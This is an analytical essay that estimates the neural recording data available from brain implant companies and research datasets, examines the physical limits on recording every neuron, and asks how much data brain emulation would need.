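Researchers who train neural networks on brain recordings increasingly combine sessions from many subjects. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, Miller, Bouchard and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 2,000 hours of spikes from the movement areas of more than 30 monkeys and humans, along with records of the movements the subjects made or attempted. If each session recorded about 100 neurons, which is typical for the electrode arrays in such experiments, the collection holds about 200,000 neuron-hours.

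Neuralink, a brain implant company, has collected far more. In October 2026 it described training a model on over 50,000 hours of neural activity from its trial participants, which equals more than 5.7 years of continuous recording (Łysoń 2026, *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*). Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, describes the 50,000 hours as time participants spent using their implants, so the amount of stored data could be somewhat smaller.

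Each Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes. The animal experiments in the previous section yielded about one neuron for every three channels. At that ratio, each implant records about 340 neurons, and the 50,000 hours contain about 17 million neuron-hours, about 85 times as many as in the collection Miller and colleagues used.

Much of this data is unlabeled, because the implant recorded neurons while people went about their day and no one noted what they intended at each moment. Neuralink used a training method that needs no labels, in which the network learns to find recurring patterns in the signals. The aim was to reduce the time participants spent recalibrating the implant, which had been about 55 minutes a week. Some now need about ten. But Łysoń reports that models trained on several participants' combined data have not yet improved live control, so for this purpose the 50,000 hours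 are still more like separate datasets, one per person, than a single large one.

Several other collections have many subjects but little data on single neurons. Precision Neuroscience, a New York company, has published an atlas that combines recordings from 70 patients at twelve medical centres. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) puts the total at over 180 hours, or about two and a half hours per patient. The company's electrodes lie on the surface of the brain and mostly pick up the combined activity of many cells. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words*, published in June 2026, describes a system that reads typed sentences from brain activity without surgery. Nine people each provided ten hours of training data, recorded with sensors outside the skull, which do not pick up single neurons.

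| Dataset | Subjects | Hours | Approximate neuron-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2025 | Over 30 monkeys and humans | 2,000 | 200,000, assuming 100 neurons per session |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Participants in its trials | Over 50,000 | 17 million, assuming 340 neurons per implant |
| Precision Neuroscience, 2026 | 70 people | Over 180 | No single-neuron count |
| Meta, 2026 | 9 people | 90 | None |

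Imaging could yield more neuron-hours than electrodes in much less recording time. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and published the data in 2025 as a test for models that predict brain activity. The session lasted about two hours and yielded 140,000 neuron-hours, nearly as many as the 2,000 hours of monkey and human data. However, the microscope measured each cell only about once per second. Seventeen one-hour sessions, each imaging a million mouse neurons, would match Neuralink's whole collection in neuron-hours.

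These datasets can't be used to estimate a growth rate. The 50,000 hours in the 2026 dataset are 25 times the 2,000 hours in the 2025 dataset, but the 2025 dataset is an academic compilation from many experiments and the 2026 dataset is a company's log of its own devices. A compilation can also grow quickly when someone gathers old recordings, even if laboratories are producing new ones no faster than before. To fit a useful trend, we would need many datasets that count neurons and hours in the same way.

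Neuralink's own cumulative total of hours is the closest thing to a consistent series. The Debrief's *Neuralink's first human trials mark one year of control through telepathy* gives 4,900 hours from three participants in early 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's Neuralink expands human trials as 12 patients clock 15,000 hours* gives 15,000 hours from 12 people by about September 2025. By October 2026, the total had passed 50,000 hours. The doubling time was a little over four months between the first two figures and about seven and a half months between the last two. Three points are too few to extrapolate from, especially since the total would keep rising even if no one else received an implant.

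### The implants that companies have now

Neuralink's current device, the N1, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads (Scientific American, *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*). A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex. In November 2026 the company said it had worked with more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the stage companies use to seek permission to sell a device. Seven of the participants are in Britain, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. The implant is still experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

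Musk estimated in August 2024 that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were providing signals in the second participant. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80 to 85% had failed in the first, which would leave 150 to 200 working. If each working electrode picked up one neuron, the second implant recorded slightly more than the 340 neurons assumed above, and the first recorded about half of that assumed number.

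Blackrock Neurotech has been in the field much longer. Its Utah array, a rigid grid of needles, has up to 128 channels, according to an older Scientific American article, and a person can have several arrays. Sacra, an investor research firm, says that surgeons have implanted them in over 30 people for research. In June 2025, when Neuralink had seven users, Neurotech Reports described it as far behind Blackrock in the number of people implanted, but Neuralink has since reached a similar number.

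| Company and device | Electrodes | People | Usual signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, N1 | 1,024 | Over 30 | Spikes from nearby neurons |
| Blackrock Neurotech, Utah array | Up to 128 per array | Over 30 | Spikes from nearby neurons |
| Precision Neuroscience, Layer 7 | Up to 1,024 per array | 70 in its atlas | Combined activity at the brain's surface |

Precision has recorded from the most people, and its arrays have as many electrodes as Neuralink's. Its atlas includes more than 100,000 electrode placements in 70 patients. That averages over 1,400 per patient, which is more than one array holds, so some patients must have had more than one array, or one that surgeons moved. The figures are not directly comparable with Neuralink's, because Precision's recordings were brief, whereas Neuralink's participants take their implants home.

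Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading its device, the Stentrode, through a blood vessel. The original version has only 16 electrodes, and they record through the vessel wall. The company hopes to make up for this with many patients. In Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*, its chief executive, Tom Oxley, says the company can build large datasets by making the procedure as common as fitting a stent, and that it plans to train a general model of brain activity on them.

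*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026), a review of implants in brain tissue, on the brain's surface and in blood vessels, notes that the groups studied are small and sometimes overlap. Adding up participants across companies and trials would therefore overstate how many people have provided data. Long-term follow-up is also incomplete, which makes it hard to say how many channels still work after several years.

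### What the companies plan

Neuralink has the most ambitious public schedule. Chang and Chen reported in *Neuralink implants BCI in 7 patients* that in mid-2025 the company presented a three-year plan that would lead to a "whole brain interface" by 2028. Secondary accounts give targets of more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Going from 1,024 to 25,000 channels in three years would mean doubling about every eight months, whereas the number of neurons recorded with electrodes in animals has doubled about every five years.

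The final product's name, "whole-brain interface", may be misleading, because the device might be able to reach any region but would sample each one extremely sparsely. At one neuron for every three channels, a 25,000-channel implant would record about 8,300 neurons, or one in every ten million in the human brain.

Neuralink seems not to have delivered the 2026 step to patients yet. Musk said that a more powerful implant could be ready during the year, according to International Business Times UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026). This was probably the 3,000-channel device, since three times 1,024 channels is 3,072. But in November 2026 Silverman still described the system as the N1, and coverage of the new trial mentions no participant with a larger implant. A prototype may well exist, since companies normally test new hardware in animals before announcing human use.

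The company has also set targets for the number of operations. *Neurotech Notables #36*, a July 2025 newsletter, reports a goal of at least 20 implants by the end of that year. It also reports, from documents seen by Bloomberg, that the company hoped to perform 2,000 operations a year by 2029. The same documents forecast 20,000 a year by 2031, according to Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031* (2025). On December 31, 2025, Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*.

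High-volume production has not yet led to large numbers of patients. The number of participants rose from 12 in September 2025 to just over 30 in November 2026, or about 16 new people a year. Reaching 2,000 operations a year by 2029 would require a more than hundredfold increase in about three years. Trials limit how many people can receive the device, so approval for general sale could make such a jump possible. However, the company has only just received permission to start the pivotal trial and has not said when it will end.

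Precision puts less weight on hardware. Its chief science officer, Benjamin Rapoport, recalls that the BRAIN Initiative, a large US research programme, once aimed for a system that could record a million neurons at once. He argues that a whole-brain interface is "more fundamentally, a data milestone". On this view, an atlas pieced together from many patients can cover the brain's main functions even if no single patient's recording does. This view suits Precision, which has short recordings from many people, and it may be right for medical devices that only need to decode speech or movement. The approach is less useful for brain emulation, because averaging across patients doesn't reveal what the unrecorded neurons were doing in any of them.

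### What a thousand implants would yield

Suppose that Neuralink or a rival reached 1,000 participants with 10,000 channels each. Together they would have 10 million channels. The number of neuron-hours they produce in a year depends on how many neurons each channel records and how long the implant records each day:

neuron-hours per year = participants × channels × neurons per channel × hours per day × 365

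The ratio of one neuron to three channels comes from good recordings in rodents. Only 15 to 20% of electrodes worked in Neuralink's first participant, so one neuron to six channels is a reasonable low estimate. That participant mostly used the implant for 6 to 8 hours a day (Neuralink, 2024), and the first three participants averaged 6.5 hours of independent use a day (The Debrief). Later totals suggest less daily use. Participants added about 35,000 hours in the 13 months to October 2026, which is a little over 4 hours a day each if there were 21 of them on average.

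| Case | Neurons per channel | Hours per day | Neuron-hours per year | Equivalent time for a whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/6 | 4 | 2.4 billion | Under 2 minutes |
| Middle | 1/3 | 6.5 | 7.9 billion | 5.5 minutes |
| High | 1 | 24 | 88 billion | 1 hour |

In the middle case, the implants would produce more than 450 times Neuralink's present collection in one year. At 200 samples a second, that is about 6 × 10¹⁵ samples. Yet recording all 86 billion neurons of one human brain would produce the same number of neuron-hours in five and a half minutes. Even the high case, in which every channel works perfectly day and night, equals about one hour of whole-brain recording.

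For low-fidelity emulation, the amount of data per person matters more than the total. In the middle case, an implant would record from about 3,300 neurons for nearly 2,400 hours a year, or 7.9 million neuron-hours per person. The person would spend many of those hours on the same kinds of activity, such as moving a cursor, and most of the neurons would be in the motor cortex if surgeons kept placing electrodes where they do now. The implant might not record from the same neurons all year, because electrodes shift slightly and signals change.

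Neuralink plans to reach 10,000 channels in 2027 and 2,000 operations a year in 2029. On that schedule, 1,000 people could have implants of this size by about 2029. Its record so far suggests a later date. The number of participants grew from 12 to just over 30 in 14 months, doubling every 10 or 11 months, and five more doublings would bring it to about 1,000 in 2031. This estimate assumes that growth stays exponential through a pivotal trial. It also includes people who have the 1,024-channel version and might need another operation to replace it.

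## Physical limits on recording more neurons

The dates in the last two sections assume that the number of recorded neurons can keep doubling until it reaches a whole brain. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) tests that assumption for the mouse. It calculates what each method would need to record all of the brain's roughly 75 million neurons 1,000 times a second, which is fast enough to catch every spike.

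"Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording" sets two limits on harm to the brain. The equipment can take up no more than 1% of the brain's volume and warm the tissue by no more than about 2°C. For a half-gram mouse brain, the temperature limit means giving off at most 40 milliwatts (mW), compared with the roughly 15 mW that the brain itself uses. Both limits are rough first guesses, but every existing method fell so far short of recording every neuron in a mouse brain that modest errors in the limits would not matter.

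### Electrodes and the tissue they destroy

A spike's voltage falls to about a third of its strength every 28 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), and beyond roughly 130 µm it is too weak to distinguish from noise. About 130,000 electrodes could put every neuron in a mouse brain within range of one, but each electrode would then pick up some 800 neurons, and its signal could not carry enough information to tell them apart. The team estimated a theoretical limit of around 100 neurons per electrode, which would require 750,000 electrodes. On an optimistic estimate, the software of the time could separate 10 neurons per electrode, which would require 7.5 million electrodes.

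Each electrode also needs a wire to the surface. With 7.5 million wires, each 4 mm long on average, the 1% rule allows each wire to be about 0.4 µm wide. Chip factories can make lines that thin, so the team thought volume alone was unlikely to rule out a complete mouse recording. By the same calculation, wires for a human brain would have to be about 14 times as long as those for a mouse and less than half as wide.

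Damage is a more serious problem than volume. Neuroscientists measure it with the butcher number, the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. Norman, who credits the term to Markus Meister, put the number at about 200 for a Utah array and 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna et al., 2025) calculated it for 28 published recordings and got somewhat higher figures for both devices.

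A device's butcher number, the number of neurons it destroys for each one it records, limits how much of a brain it can record. A device with a butcher number of B can record at most 1/(1 + B) of the brain's neurons.

| Device | Norman's figure | 2025 survey | Most it could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah array | 200 | 270–290 | 0.5% |
| Neuropixels probe | 2.5 | 4.6 in animals, 8.7 in people | 10–29% |
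| Least destructive probe in the survey | | 1.5 | 40% |
| Target for a near-complete recording | | 0.05 | 95% |

The survey counts only the neurons lost when the probe goes in. Scar tissue then forms around rigid probes, and most neurons within 100 µm can die. Kaszás and colleagues calculate that recording every neuron in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, at three neurons per electrode, would take about 600 needles, each no more than 4.6 µm thick. A Neuropixels needle's cross-section is about 100 times as large as that of one of these needles. The needles would be only 40 µm apart, so if they caused as much scarring as today's rigid probes can, the damage would reach all the tissue between them.

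### Light, ultrasound and magnetic fields

Microscopes avoid most of this damage, but brain tissue scatters light. Visible light typically travels only 25 to 200 µm before it changes direction, so ordinary fluorescence microscopes can see only a few hundred micrometres into a mouse's brain, which is nearly 10 mm across. Even near the surface, images of different neurons blur together. In one system that films the whole upper surface of the mouse cortex, each apparent cell may be a mixture of 1 to 15 neurons (Machado, Kauvar and Deisseroth, 2022, *Multiregion neuronal activity*).

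Two-photon microscopes see deeper because they use pulses of infrared light, which scatters less. The dye glows only where the beam is focused, so the light's origin is known even if it scatters on the way out. This extends the range to a little over 1 mm. Surgeons can also replace the top of a mouse's skull with curved glass, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that such a window gives access to an estimated 800,000 to 1.1 million neurons. The imaging record may have stalled at about 1 million because experimenters already record most of the neurons they can see from above. Lenses or optical fibres inside the brain would reach further, but they displace tissue, as electrodes do.

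Ultrasound passes through soft tissue much more easily than light does, but fine detail requires high frequencies, which the brain absorbs. At 100 megahertz (MHz), ultrasound could resolve about 15 µm, roughly the size of a cell, but it would lose 99.999% of its power in each centimetre of brain, and skull bone absorbs even more. At the frequencies that get through, the resolution is closer to 100 µm, and a cube of mouse cortex 100 µm on each side contains about 90 neurons.

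Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can image the whole brain. Standard functional MRI tracks blood flow, which responds over a second or two and blurs activity across about a millimetre. Researchers are developing molecules that would make MRI sensitive to neural activity itself, but the scanner would still measure water, and a water molecule drifts about 37 µm in the tenth of a second that a measurement takes. A cube that wide holds four or five neurons. Scanning faster reduces the drift but weakens the signal.

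### Heat and data

Two-photon imaging also heats the brain. Each neuron needs at least one laser pulse each time the microscope measures it, so the heat rises in proportion to the recording speed. The first three rows below come from the 2013 analysis, and the last two scale its laser figure to lower speeds.

| Method, applied to a whole mouse brain | Heat | Multiple of the 40 mW limit |
|---|---|---|
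| Amplifiers inside the brain, one per ten neurons, at the theoretical minimum | 500 mW | 12 |
| Wireless tag chips of the early 2010s | 8 W | 200 |
| Two-photon imaging, 1,000 measurements a second | 10 W | 250 |
| Two-photon imaging, 200 a second | 2 W | 50 |
| Two-photon imaging, 2 a second | 20 mW | 0.5 |

By this calculation, a laser could scan a whole mouse brain without overheating it at the speed of the million-neuron recording, but not at the speed needed to detect spikes. The figures assume a single weak pulse per measurement. One typical mouse experiment used about 1,500 times as much energy per spot, which would overheat the brain even at two measurements a second. Much brighter dyes could reduce the heat at spike-detection speed to around 100 mW. Proteins that produce their own light would generate even less heat because they need no laser.

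Electrodes cause little heating as long as their amplifiers stay outside the skull. Some engineers have proposed instead scattering tiny chips through the brain to record nearby neurons and send out the data wirelessly. But each chip needs an amplifier inside the brain, and real amplifiers draw 6 to 10 times the theoretical minimum in the table.

The chips would also have to send their data out of the brain. Recording whether each mouse neuron fired in each millisecond produces 75 gigabits a second, which the team rounded up to 100. An optical fibre can easily carry that much, but radio cannot. Transmitters on the same frequency interfere unless they are about a wavelength apart, and at 10 gigahertz the wavelength is 3 cm, several times the width of a mouse brain. All the chips would therefore have to share one channel, and sending so much data through it would take too much power.

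Most neurons are silent most of the time, so compression could shrink the data about 20-fold at an average firing rate of five spikes a second. Infrared light and ultrasound are also better carriers than radio, because their short wavelengths allow many transmitters to work side by side.

### The case that electrodes could record a whole cortex

Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019) are more optimistic. In *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*, they considered the strength and electrical properties of known materials, the noise in recordings, the space between cells and the heat from electronics, and concluded that engineers should be able to make rigid electrodes that record essentially every neuron in the cortex at once.

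UC San Diego's *Wired to Think* describes the proposed device, a very thin diamond needle covered in five layers. From the inside out, these are the wires, mineral insulation, a conducting shield, more insulation and the electrodes. Diamond is useful because it is extremely stiff, which helps a thin needle resist buckling. The force a needle can take before it buckles falls with the fourth power of its width, so a needle half as wide buckles under a sixteenth of the force. According to the 2013 analysis, a tungsten needle 10 µm wide and 2 mm long would buckle at about the force it takes to push a thicker electrode into a rat's cortex. Diamond is more than twice as stiff as tungsten, so a diamond needle could be somewhat thinner and withstand the same force.

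The heat budget would be tight. A common guideline for implants allows 40 mW per square centimetre. Mouse cortex has about 110,000 neurons under each square millimetre, so electronics resting on the brain could use about 3.6 billionths of a watt per neuron. An amplifier running at the theoretical minimum power uses 60 billionths of a watt, so it would have to record from at least 17 neurons. A real amplifier would have to record from between 100 and 170, which is at or beyond the estimated limit for telling neurons apart. The design therefore needs better amplifiers, or a way to keep them or their heat away from the brain.

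Kleinfeld's team made this case for the cortex of rodents and small primates. The mouse neocortex contains about 8.6 million of the brain's 70 million neurons, while the cerebellum has about 52 million. Recording every neuron in the neocortex would therefore cover about an eighth of the neurons in a mouse brain. The team also said that recording from the brainstem and spinal cord of moving animals would require better flexible electrodes.

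Six years later, Kaszás and colleagues concluded that the physics of insertion fundamentally limits how densely electrodes can be packed. This does not directly contradict the earlier conclusion, since a needle can be physically possible to make and still do too much harm when thousands are inserted together. The evidence so far favours the more cautious view of Kaszás and colleagues. Carbon fibres 4 to 8 µm wide are close to the required thickness and cause little scarring, but the survey's largest arrays have only 64 of them, with one electrode each. At the density Kaszás and colleagues calculated, a mouse's cortex would need about 57,000 needles with 50 electrodes each.

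### Ways round the limits

Voltage imaging, which could let microscopes match the timing of electrodes, has made the most measurable progress of the proposed alternatives. In 2023, researchers recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, a quarter to a third of its brain, more than 200 times a second. That is at least 5 million samples a second, more than twice the rate of the million-neuron mouse recording. However, the data came from a single transparent fish. In the mouse cortex, a 2024 experiment recorded just over 300 spiking neurons for more than 20 minutes. Scattering and heat still limit voltage imaging, and it needs brighter dyes because a shorter measurement collects less light.

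Molecular recording would avoid both problems by storing the data inside the neurons. *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) proposed doing this with DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA. Researchers would alter the enzyme to make more copying errors when calcium is high, as it is when a neuron fires. As the enzyme copied a known stretch of DNA, its errors would record the neuron's activity over time. Researchers would later read this record by sequencing the DNA, which was getting cheaper faster than computing was. Every neuron could record at once, without wires, lasers or transmitters.

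Timing is the main difficulty. The fastest natural polymerases copy about 1,000 DNA letters a second, but not at a steady pace, so copies that start together soon drift apart. The 2013 analysis found that even with 10,000 copies being made at once in each cell, the record would lose its 10-millisecond precision within seconds unless something kept the copies in step. Making that many copies would also produce a genome's worth of new DNA every five minutes. A recorder accurate only to within seconds looked much easier to build.

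Molecular recording of whole brains at the speed of spikes remains a proposal. In 2011, Kording acknowledged that no one had yet made a polymerase that responded to neural activity. In their 2025 summary of recording progress since 2008, Zanichelli and colleagues list advances from electrodes, calcium imaging and voltage imaging, but none from molecular recording.

Ultrasound might be more useful for communicating with implanted chips than for imaging. At 10 MHz its wavelength is 150 µm, so many small devices could transmit at once, and about a third of the signal's power passes through each centimetre of tissue. The 2013 paper suggested that ultrasound could both power the chips and carry their data, but the chips would still have to use far less energy. For imaging, researchers are trying to improve on the 100 µm resolution with better processing and with genetic changes that make active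 cells easier to detect. Neither approach yet allows ultrasound to record single neurons throughout a brain.

Other groups combine electrodes with living cells. In some biohybrid designs, neurons carried on the implant grow into the brain and form connections there, so surgeons don't have to push a wire to every recording site. In 2025, Kaszás and colleagues considered the approach promising but found that no one had made a working version that could be scaled up. They concluded that recording every neuron in the cortex would require fundamentally new methods.

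### What the limits do to the trend line

Zanichelli and colleagues also doubt that existing methods can record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron. They expect that doing so will "likely remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future", and they recommend learning how to infer activity from wiring maps instead. They describe going from 1 million to 100 million recorded neurons as a key challenge for the next decade. That would take 6.6 doublings, or one every 18 months, which is slightly faster than the imaging trend. They add that physical limits may eventually stop further growth.

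Extrapolating a straight line on a logarithmic plot assumes that every doubling is equally achievable. For imaging in mice, the first three doublings from today's record would cover the rest of the cortex, and the next three would cover the rest of the brain, which lies beneath and behind it. Experimenters reached 1 million neurons by scanning more of the brain's surface faster, but even a better microscope of the same kind cannot image the bottom of the brain. The imaging trend's projection of 10 to 12 years to a complete mouse recording is therefore closer to a best case than a central estimate.

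The trend could continue if a new method takes over, but the past growth rate doesn't show when that method will arrive or whether it will work in people. This matters most for the human brain, because all the early projected dates for a complete human recording come from extending the imaging trend.

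## How much neural data would be enough

The limits on recording matter less if a model can be built from a small part of a brain's activity. The most demanding target is to record every neuron in a human brain fast enough to capture spikes, which would take almost a million times today's best recording rate. The least demanding proposals would add a modest amount of brain data to the training of an ordinary language model, and existing datasets may already be large enough for that. These targets are about 20 doublings apart, while estimates of today's recording rate differ by about four doublings and published growth rates for any one method differ by a factor of about two. The target is therefore the least certain input to a projection, and several proposals have no published figure for how much data they need.

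### Every neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues' standard is 200 samples a second for each neuron. At that rate, a complete recording takes 17 trillion samples a second for a human, 14 billion for a mouse and 28 million for a fruit fly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of their report, shows recording rates approaching whole-brain coverage only for the fly and the worm.

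These targets specify how fast to record but not for how long, and a complete recording could still be too short to show how the brain learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats learning as the critical uncertainty. Connections between neurons change over hours and days, and a model that leaves this out might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To find the rules behind these changes, the memo proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how each type changes. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but leaves open how many are needed. It argues that coarse brain recordings probably could not replace them, because each coarse signal averages thousands to millions of neurons and many different rules would produce the same average.

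Mineault and colleagues agree that recording every neuron would be ideal, but they expect that on current trends it will come too late to matter for AI safety. They conclude that researchers must record a sample and hope that it represents the rest.

### A sample of neurons

Recording only a sample of neurons could work because neurons duplicate much of one another's activity. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026) compares a brain region to a choir of a thousand voices, where listening to 1% of the singers gives a good idea of the music. How well sampling works depends on how many distinct patterns of activity the region produces at once.

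Neuroscientists use "dimensionality" to mean how many numbers are needed to describe the activity of a group of neurons. Two neurons that always rise and fall together have one dimension, because one number describes both, while two that vary independently have two. A million neurons could have anywhere from one dimension to a million. If they had few, recording a small sample of the neurons would reveal nearly everything the population was doing.

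Manley, Demas and colleagues in Vaziri's group imaged about a million neurons across the mouse cortex for *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024). They found that the number of dimensions in the neural activity kept growing with the number of neurons recorded and never levelled off. This counts against relying on small samples, because each larger recording revealed patterns that the smaller ones had missed. The additional patterns were fine-grained and spread across the whole cortex, so recording one patch thoroughly would not have captured them either.

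The same experiment also gave a reason for optimism, because half of the variance in neural activity lay in just sixteen dimensions, all related to the animal's behaviour. Many neurons share each of these large patterns, so a modest sample can reveal them even if individual cells are noisy. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, an earlier study of monkey visual cortex, likewise found that tens of neurons were enough to identify the dominant shared patterns. A model that only had to reproduce a mouse's movements might need little beyond such patterns.

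For low-fidelity emulation, though, the sixteen dimensions may be less useful than the rest. Because they track behaviour, a video camera could supply some of the same information much more cheaply. The remaining dimensions had no immediate link to behaviour, and Manley and colleagues suggest that they reflect internal and possibly cognitive processes. Brain recordings are supposed to add this kind of information to video and text, but detecting it takes the most neurons.

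Mineault and colleagues tried to turn dimensionality into a number. They analysed existing recordings from worms, zebrafish and mice, and counted the patterns that could be measured reliably. The count followed a power law:

dimensions ∝ (neurons recorded)^α

The exponent α ranged from 0.5 in a zebrafish dataset to 0.91 in a mouse dataset. Under this law, recording 1% of the neurons reveals 10% of the dimensions if α is 0.5, but only 1.5% if α is 0.91. Extending the curves to a whole mouse brain gave between about 10,000 and 1 million dimensions. The lower figure came from recordings of mice behaving spontaneously, made with the same kind of microscope as the million-neuron recording. The higher figure came from experiments that also showed the mice images, which Mineault and colleagues speculate explains the difference. Both figures also depend on how long the recordings were and how varied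 the mice's behaviour was, so longer or more varied experiments might raise them.

Other ways of counting are more encouraging. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* used a measure that gives most weight to the largest patterns, and found that dimensionality grew more slowly than the number of neurons, so each additional neuron added less. The two results are compatible because a long tail of small patterns hardly affects a count weighted towards large ones. The open question is whether an emulation needs the small patterns, and no one has yet built a model good enough to find out.

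### Filling the gaps with a wiring map

A connectome could reduce the number of neurons that need recording, because it shows how the recorded cells influence the others. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network stood in for a brain. The student network had the same wiring but lacked information about the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

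The student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The number of neurons it had to observe depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Without the wiring map, the predictions failed. Two of the teachers used real fruit fly wiring, from circuits for movement and for sensing direction, but their activity was simulated.

If the result held for mammals, a larger brain would not necessarily need a larger sample. But Manley and colleagues found that dimensionality rises with the number of neurons in the mouse cortex. The theory and the experiment suggest that a mouse would need a much larger sample than a fly, though still a small fraction of its brain. Neither gives a figure for a whole animal. As a rough guide, recording about one neuron per dimension would mean recording 10,000 to 1 million neurons in a mouse.

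No one has made the corresponding estimate for people. If a human brain required recording the same share of neurons as a mouse brain, the sample would be between 12 million and 1.2 billion neurons. The share could be smaller, since the number of dimensions in neural activity grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a network built from a wiring map of the fly's well-studied motion-detecting circuits. The network was trained to detect motion, without any neural recordings, and its predictions agreed with neural measurements from 26 earlier studies. The method benefited from knowing what the circuit was for, and no one can write down a similar training task for most of a human brain.

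Wiring data is also incomplete. At the Foresight Institute workshop, Barry Bentley reported that synapses link only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of the remaining correlation may come from chemicals that spread between cells without crossing a synapse, and a standard wiring map does not show this signaling. Few mammalian datasets include both wiring and activity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes one that has both for nearly 12,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. That is enough neurons to meet the low estimate, but they all come from one part of the brain.

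### Learning from hours of recordings

Low-fidelity emulation relies instead on distillation, a machine learning technique that trains one system to reproduce what another does without copying its parts. A commenter on *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading* argues that image models already do this in part, because they learn from descriptions that human visual systems produced. On this view, the builder needs enough examples of a brain's inputs, activity and behaviour, and can ignore most of its chemistry.

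The essay that puts a number on this most directly is Cosmic Echo's *Possibilities for low-fidelity mind uploading*. It proposes recording EEG, the electrical signals that sensors pick up on the scalp, while people go about their daily lives. A network would learn to predict each moment of the signal from the moments before, much as a language model predicts the next word. The essay estimates the data needed by analogy with Llama-70b, a language model trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words):

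1. A larger model could reach the same ability with about 1.5 trillion tokens.
2. Showing the model the same data 15 times would reduce the new data needed to 120 billion tokens.
3. Human thought produces about 3 tokens a second.
4. The project would therefore need 84 million hours of EEG.

The last step is wrong. At 3 tokens a second, 120 billion tokens take 40 billion seconds, or about 11 million hours. A total of 84 million hours would mean a brain produces only one token every two and a half seconds. The second step has a smaller error, since 1.5 trillion divided by 15 is 100 billion, not 120 billion. The essay also mentions a range of 3 to 10 tokens a second, and at 10 tokens a second, 120 billion tokens would take about 3.3 million hours.

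Even 11 million hours is about 16 human lifetimes, so no single person could supply the data. The essay suggests recording 10,000 people for 500 days, at a cost of around a billion dollars. With the corrected figure, each person would need to wear the sensors for only a little over two hours a day.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that a model learns as much from a third of a second of EEG as from a token of text. The essay argues that 64 channels of EEG might contain more information than a token, but much of that information may be noise or have little to do with thought. The memo's objection to averaged signals also applies fully to EEG. As evidence that the approach can scale, the essay cites an experiment that decoded imagined speech from 22 people with 60% accuracy, which is far short of generating a mind.

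Measurements of how EEG models improve with more data don't show how much would be enough either. Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, trained five kinds of network on four datasets, varying the number of people and the amount of data from each. With enough people in the training set, about two minutes of data per person was sufficient for recognising imagined movements, four minutes for detecting abnormal EEGs and three hours for classifying sleep stages. They recommend recruiting more people before recording each one for longer, though they cite an image-decoding study whose results suggest the opposite. All three tasks involve choosing between a few categories, and a model can stop improving at such a task long before it has learned everything the signal contains.

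Recordings from single neurons give firmer estimates, but for much smaller goals. Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies of sensory digital twins, networks that predict how neurons in a visual area respond to an image. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of recording time, so steady improvement required exponentially more data. They then estimated how long experimenters would need to record to predict 80% of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses:

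| Visual area | Hours of recording |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 (first stage of visual cortex) | 3 |
| Mouse V1 | 8 |
| Macaque V4 (a later stage) | 26 |

These figures apply mostly to still images similar to those in the training data. The twins have a shared core, which represents what the area computes, and a separate readout for each neuron. The core is more valuable, but it improves far more slowly with more data. Based on slopes fitted to one mouse dataset, an improvement that takes twice as much data for the readout takes about 180 times as much for the core.

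Experimenters can pool data from many animals to train the core. One team trained a core on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. With that core, a model needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match one trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* reports a similar benefit for decoding movement. Its network, pretrained on up to 2,000 hours of recordings, beat networks trained from scratch when the new task had up to an hour and a half of data.

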